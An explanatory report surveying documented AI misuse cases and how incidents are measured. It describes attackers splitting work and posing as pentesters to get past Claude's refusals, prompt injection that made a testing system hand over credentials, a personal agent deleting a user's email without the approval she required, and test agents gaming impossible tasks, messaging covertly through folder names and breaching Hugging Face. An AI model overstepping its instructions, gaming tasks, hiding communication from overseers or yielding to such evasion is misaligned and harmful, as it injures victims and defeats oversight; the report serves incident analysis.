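In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group broke into a handful of its targets.

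The hackers built a program that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. They relied mostly on free hacking tools that anyone can download.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. People still chose the targets and decided what to steal. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

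At its busiest, the group's system made several requests per second. Anthropic eventually detected this sustained activity and spent the next ten days banning accounts and working out how far the campaign had spread.

Some security researchers objected that they couldn't check this account. Kevin Beaumont, quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organizations look for the same attacker. He also called the techniques "off-the-shelf". A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the publication "90% Flex 10% Value". Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered similar doubts.

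The complaint about evidence is fair. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the 80% to 90% figure, and the company benefits if people think its models are powerful and its detection works. The point about ordinary techniques is weaker, because Anthropic also said the techniques were ordinary. Its main claim was that the attack took little human labor, and attackers can save a lot of labor even with ordinary tools.

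Anthropic has since become more open. Its 2026 report gives internet addresses, domains or malware names for several operations. Two months earlier, Microsoft had described the methods behind part of one of these operations, a Russian espionage campaign.

Anthropic didn't say which Claude model GTG-1002 used, but the model's price probably made little difference to a well-funded state group.

### A hacktivist using stolen keys

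In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organizations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had breached at least 14.

For a month, the activist ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys, the codes a developer uses to identify which customer to bill. Companies sometimes leave these keys in software they publish. The activist built a scanner to find them, then switched between the working keys so the requests blended in with the key owners' normal traffic.

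An attacker with a stolen key pays nothing for tokens, so the token part of c in the earlier profit formula is zero at any list price. A price cut would therefore have made no difference to this attacker. Blocking a stolen key also cuts off its owner, who is one of the victims.

With Claude's help, the activist developed an attack that exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The attack worked on at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, some of which showed people's political opinions, and built a search engine on the dark web where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

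Anthropic cites this case as evidence that people without much skill can now carry out sophisticated attacks. That may be true, but this attacker thought of rotating stolen keys to hide among legitimate customers, so they were probably not a beginner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a clearer example, a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

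Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, also used a victim's key for about three weeks. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys with an ordinary scanning tool. Claude helped the criminals understand the unfamiliar systems they broke into.

Anthropic concludes from its hacking cases that saving labor makes more targets worth attacking, as the cost models also predict. It doesn't report what the attackers spent or earned, so its cases fit this argument but don't measure the effect.

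### Dating apps with thousands of invented people

Low prices probably mattered more to a Chinese app studio that ran over 20 dating apps. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles its users saw were invented people played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas, which had sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users bought in-app coins to keep talking.

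Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model the studio used. The table estimates what those messages would cost to write. It assumes the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 50 for each message, and that a human writer takes 30 seconds per message and earns an invented wage of $5 an hour.

| Writer | Cost of 2.36 million messages | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| A person | $98,000 | $3.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5,300 | 21 cents |
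| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $530 | 2 cents |

Most of the savings come from replacing the person. Switching to the newer Haiku would save another 19 cents per user, which matters only if the studio earns very little from each user. Anthropic does not say how much the victims paid.

The studio also hired real people for things Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls, and mixed their profiles in with the invented ones. A small model from another company suggested replies that these workers could send with one tap. The studio still has to pay these workers when tokens get cheaper.

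Refusal training didn't stop the operation. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed that the user was being deceived for money. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few of these, including some where users mentioned serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway.

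### Free accounts and older models

An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts to build malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the operator split the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks. The operator used Claude to build and test the tools, not to run live attacks, so Anthropic's account of the case doesn't show how many people the tools harmed.

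The model's tier made a clear difference in a biology case. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher planning experiments on how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Such work could help scientists recognize a natural pandemic strain early, but it could also help someone create a new strain capable of causing a pandemic. Anthropic doesn't claim the researcher meant harm.

Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4, then switched to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic had released both models without the stronger weapons protections. It judged that the models provided limited help, mostly with data analysis, study design and similar support.

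This case partly supports Anthropic's policy of giving weaker models lighter protections, since the researcher ended up with less capable help. But it shows that people look for the models with the fewest restrictions, and that an old, small model can still be useful to them. The estimate that the models helped little comes from Anthropic, which was assessing its own product.

Another group of researchers avoided Claude's restrictions by using a platform that sent biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days.

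### When the agent's owner is the victim

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people can run on their own computers and connect to their email and messaging apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email, although she had asked it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

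Yue explained that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the program shortens the conversation history to make room for more. In the process, the agent lost her instruction to wait. A permission check built into the program would have been safer, because it doesn't rely on the model's memory.

Outsiders can also turn an agent against its owner. Anthropic reports that opportunistic criminals' methods include planting instructions in OpenClaw agents, but it doesn't say how often this succeeds.

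Anthropic gives more detail about an attack on a company that sells AI services. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in the company's automated testing system, which then handed over its credentials, including keys to models from several developers. The criminal used those keys for further attacks.

The same criminal then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days, changing the method slightly for each one. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these attacks worked or which model the first company's system used.

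Another group lured customers by advertising discounted access to Claude, but secretly sent their requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest well-documented case of agents causing harm together began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

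OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal server. They found that they could leave messages for one another in the server's folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. One agent assigned work to many others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

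About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They gained administrator-level control over part of the company's systems and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI was slow to notice. Its agents had already used the server to exchange messages in May. On June 27, a security tool detected agents probing the internal network, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI detected further suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

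The attack is weak evidence about cheap agents because the main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI describes as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", and the agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. It shows that a group of capable agents can achieve things that none of them could alone, but not whether small models could organize themselves in the same way.

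METR's investigation took three investigators six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of free API credits. They still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, but METR says it has noted any omission that is important to its conclusions.

### Who can see the harm

Developers mostly learn about misuse of their own models, and only the misuse that their safeguards or investigators detect. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose ones that were notable or new. They therefore leave out much of the routine fraud and spam that low prices should affect most.

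The cases don't show whether criminals prefer cheap models. Only one involved Anthropic's most expensive models, Fable and Mythos, but those models also have stronger safeguards. For most of the others, Anthropic doesn't say whether the attacker used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which have very different prices.

Developers have even less information about how people use downloaded models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account did not affect it. If the consultant had also used a local model to write the software, Anthropic would probably never have known about it.

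Victims often can't tell which model attacked them. Hugging Face realized an AI agent had carried out the July attack, but didn't know whose it was until OpenAI came forward. OpenAI made its public announcement five days after Hugging Face made its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved in an incident and which safeguards were active, according to The Decoder.

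Even users may be wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic says Moonshot AI passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so this claim needs outside confirmation.

These gaps could make published cases very misleading. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Models run by a developer | Downloaded models |
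|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share in which somebody identifies the model | 20% | 1% |
| Share of those cases that somebody publishes | 5% | 10% |
| Published cases | 10 | 3 |

In this example, criminals use downloaded models for three-quarters of the crimes, but those models appear in fewer than a quarter of the published cases.

### Counting incidents

None of these case reports gives the number of incidents per session or per task, which researchers would need to compare the safety of two models. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cybersecurity rules. But calculating the rate of misuse would also require the total number of accounts and an estimate of how many offenders the company missed.

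Bans are also a poor measure of the number of crimes. One group may have thousands of accounts, while the French-speaking activist used other people's accounts. If Anthropic banned twice as many accounts next year, misuse might have doubled or its classifiers might have improved.

OpenAI's replay study does give rates, but they are for misbehavior in chats, most of which probably caused no serious harm.

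The AI Incident Database groups press reports by the incident they describe. It lists GTG-1002 as one incident with 34 reports, including the article by Ars Technica. This makes it useful for showing that a type of incident has happened and for finding conflicting accounts.

The number of entries is much less informative. An espionage campaign against 30 organizations counts as one incident, and so might a single deleted inbox. Journalists also favor what is new, so the hundredth espionage campaign run largely by AI may get very little coverage, even though the first got a lot. A rise in entries could reflect more dangerous agents, more people using them or more interest from the press.

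Developers have much of the information needed for a better measure, because they record usage for billing and track the misuse they confirm. They could publish the number of confirmed incidents per million sessions for each model, along with how they looked for incidents. Outsiders could then compare a developer's small models with its large ones, though not with models that people have downloaded.
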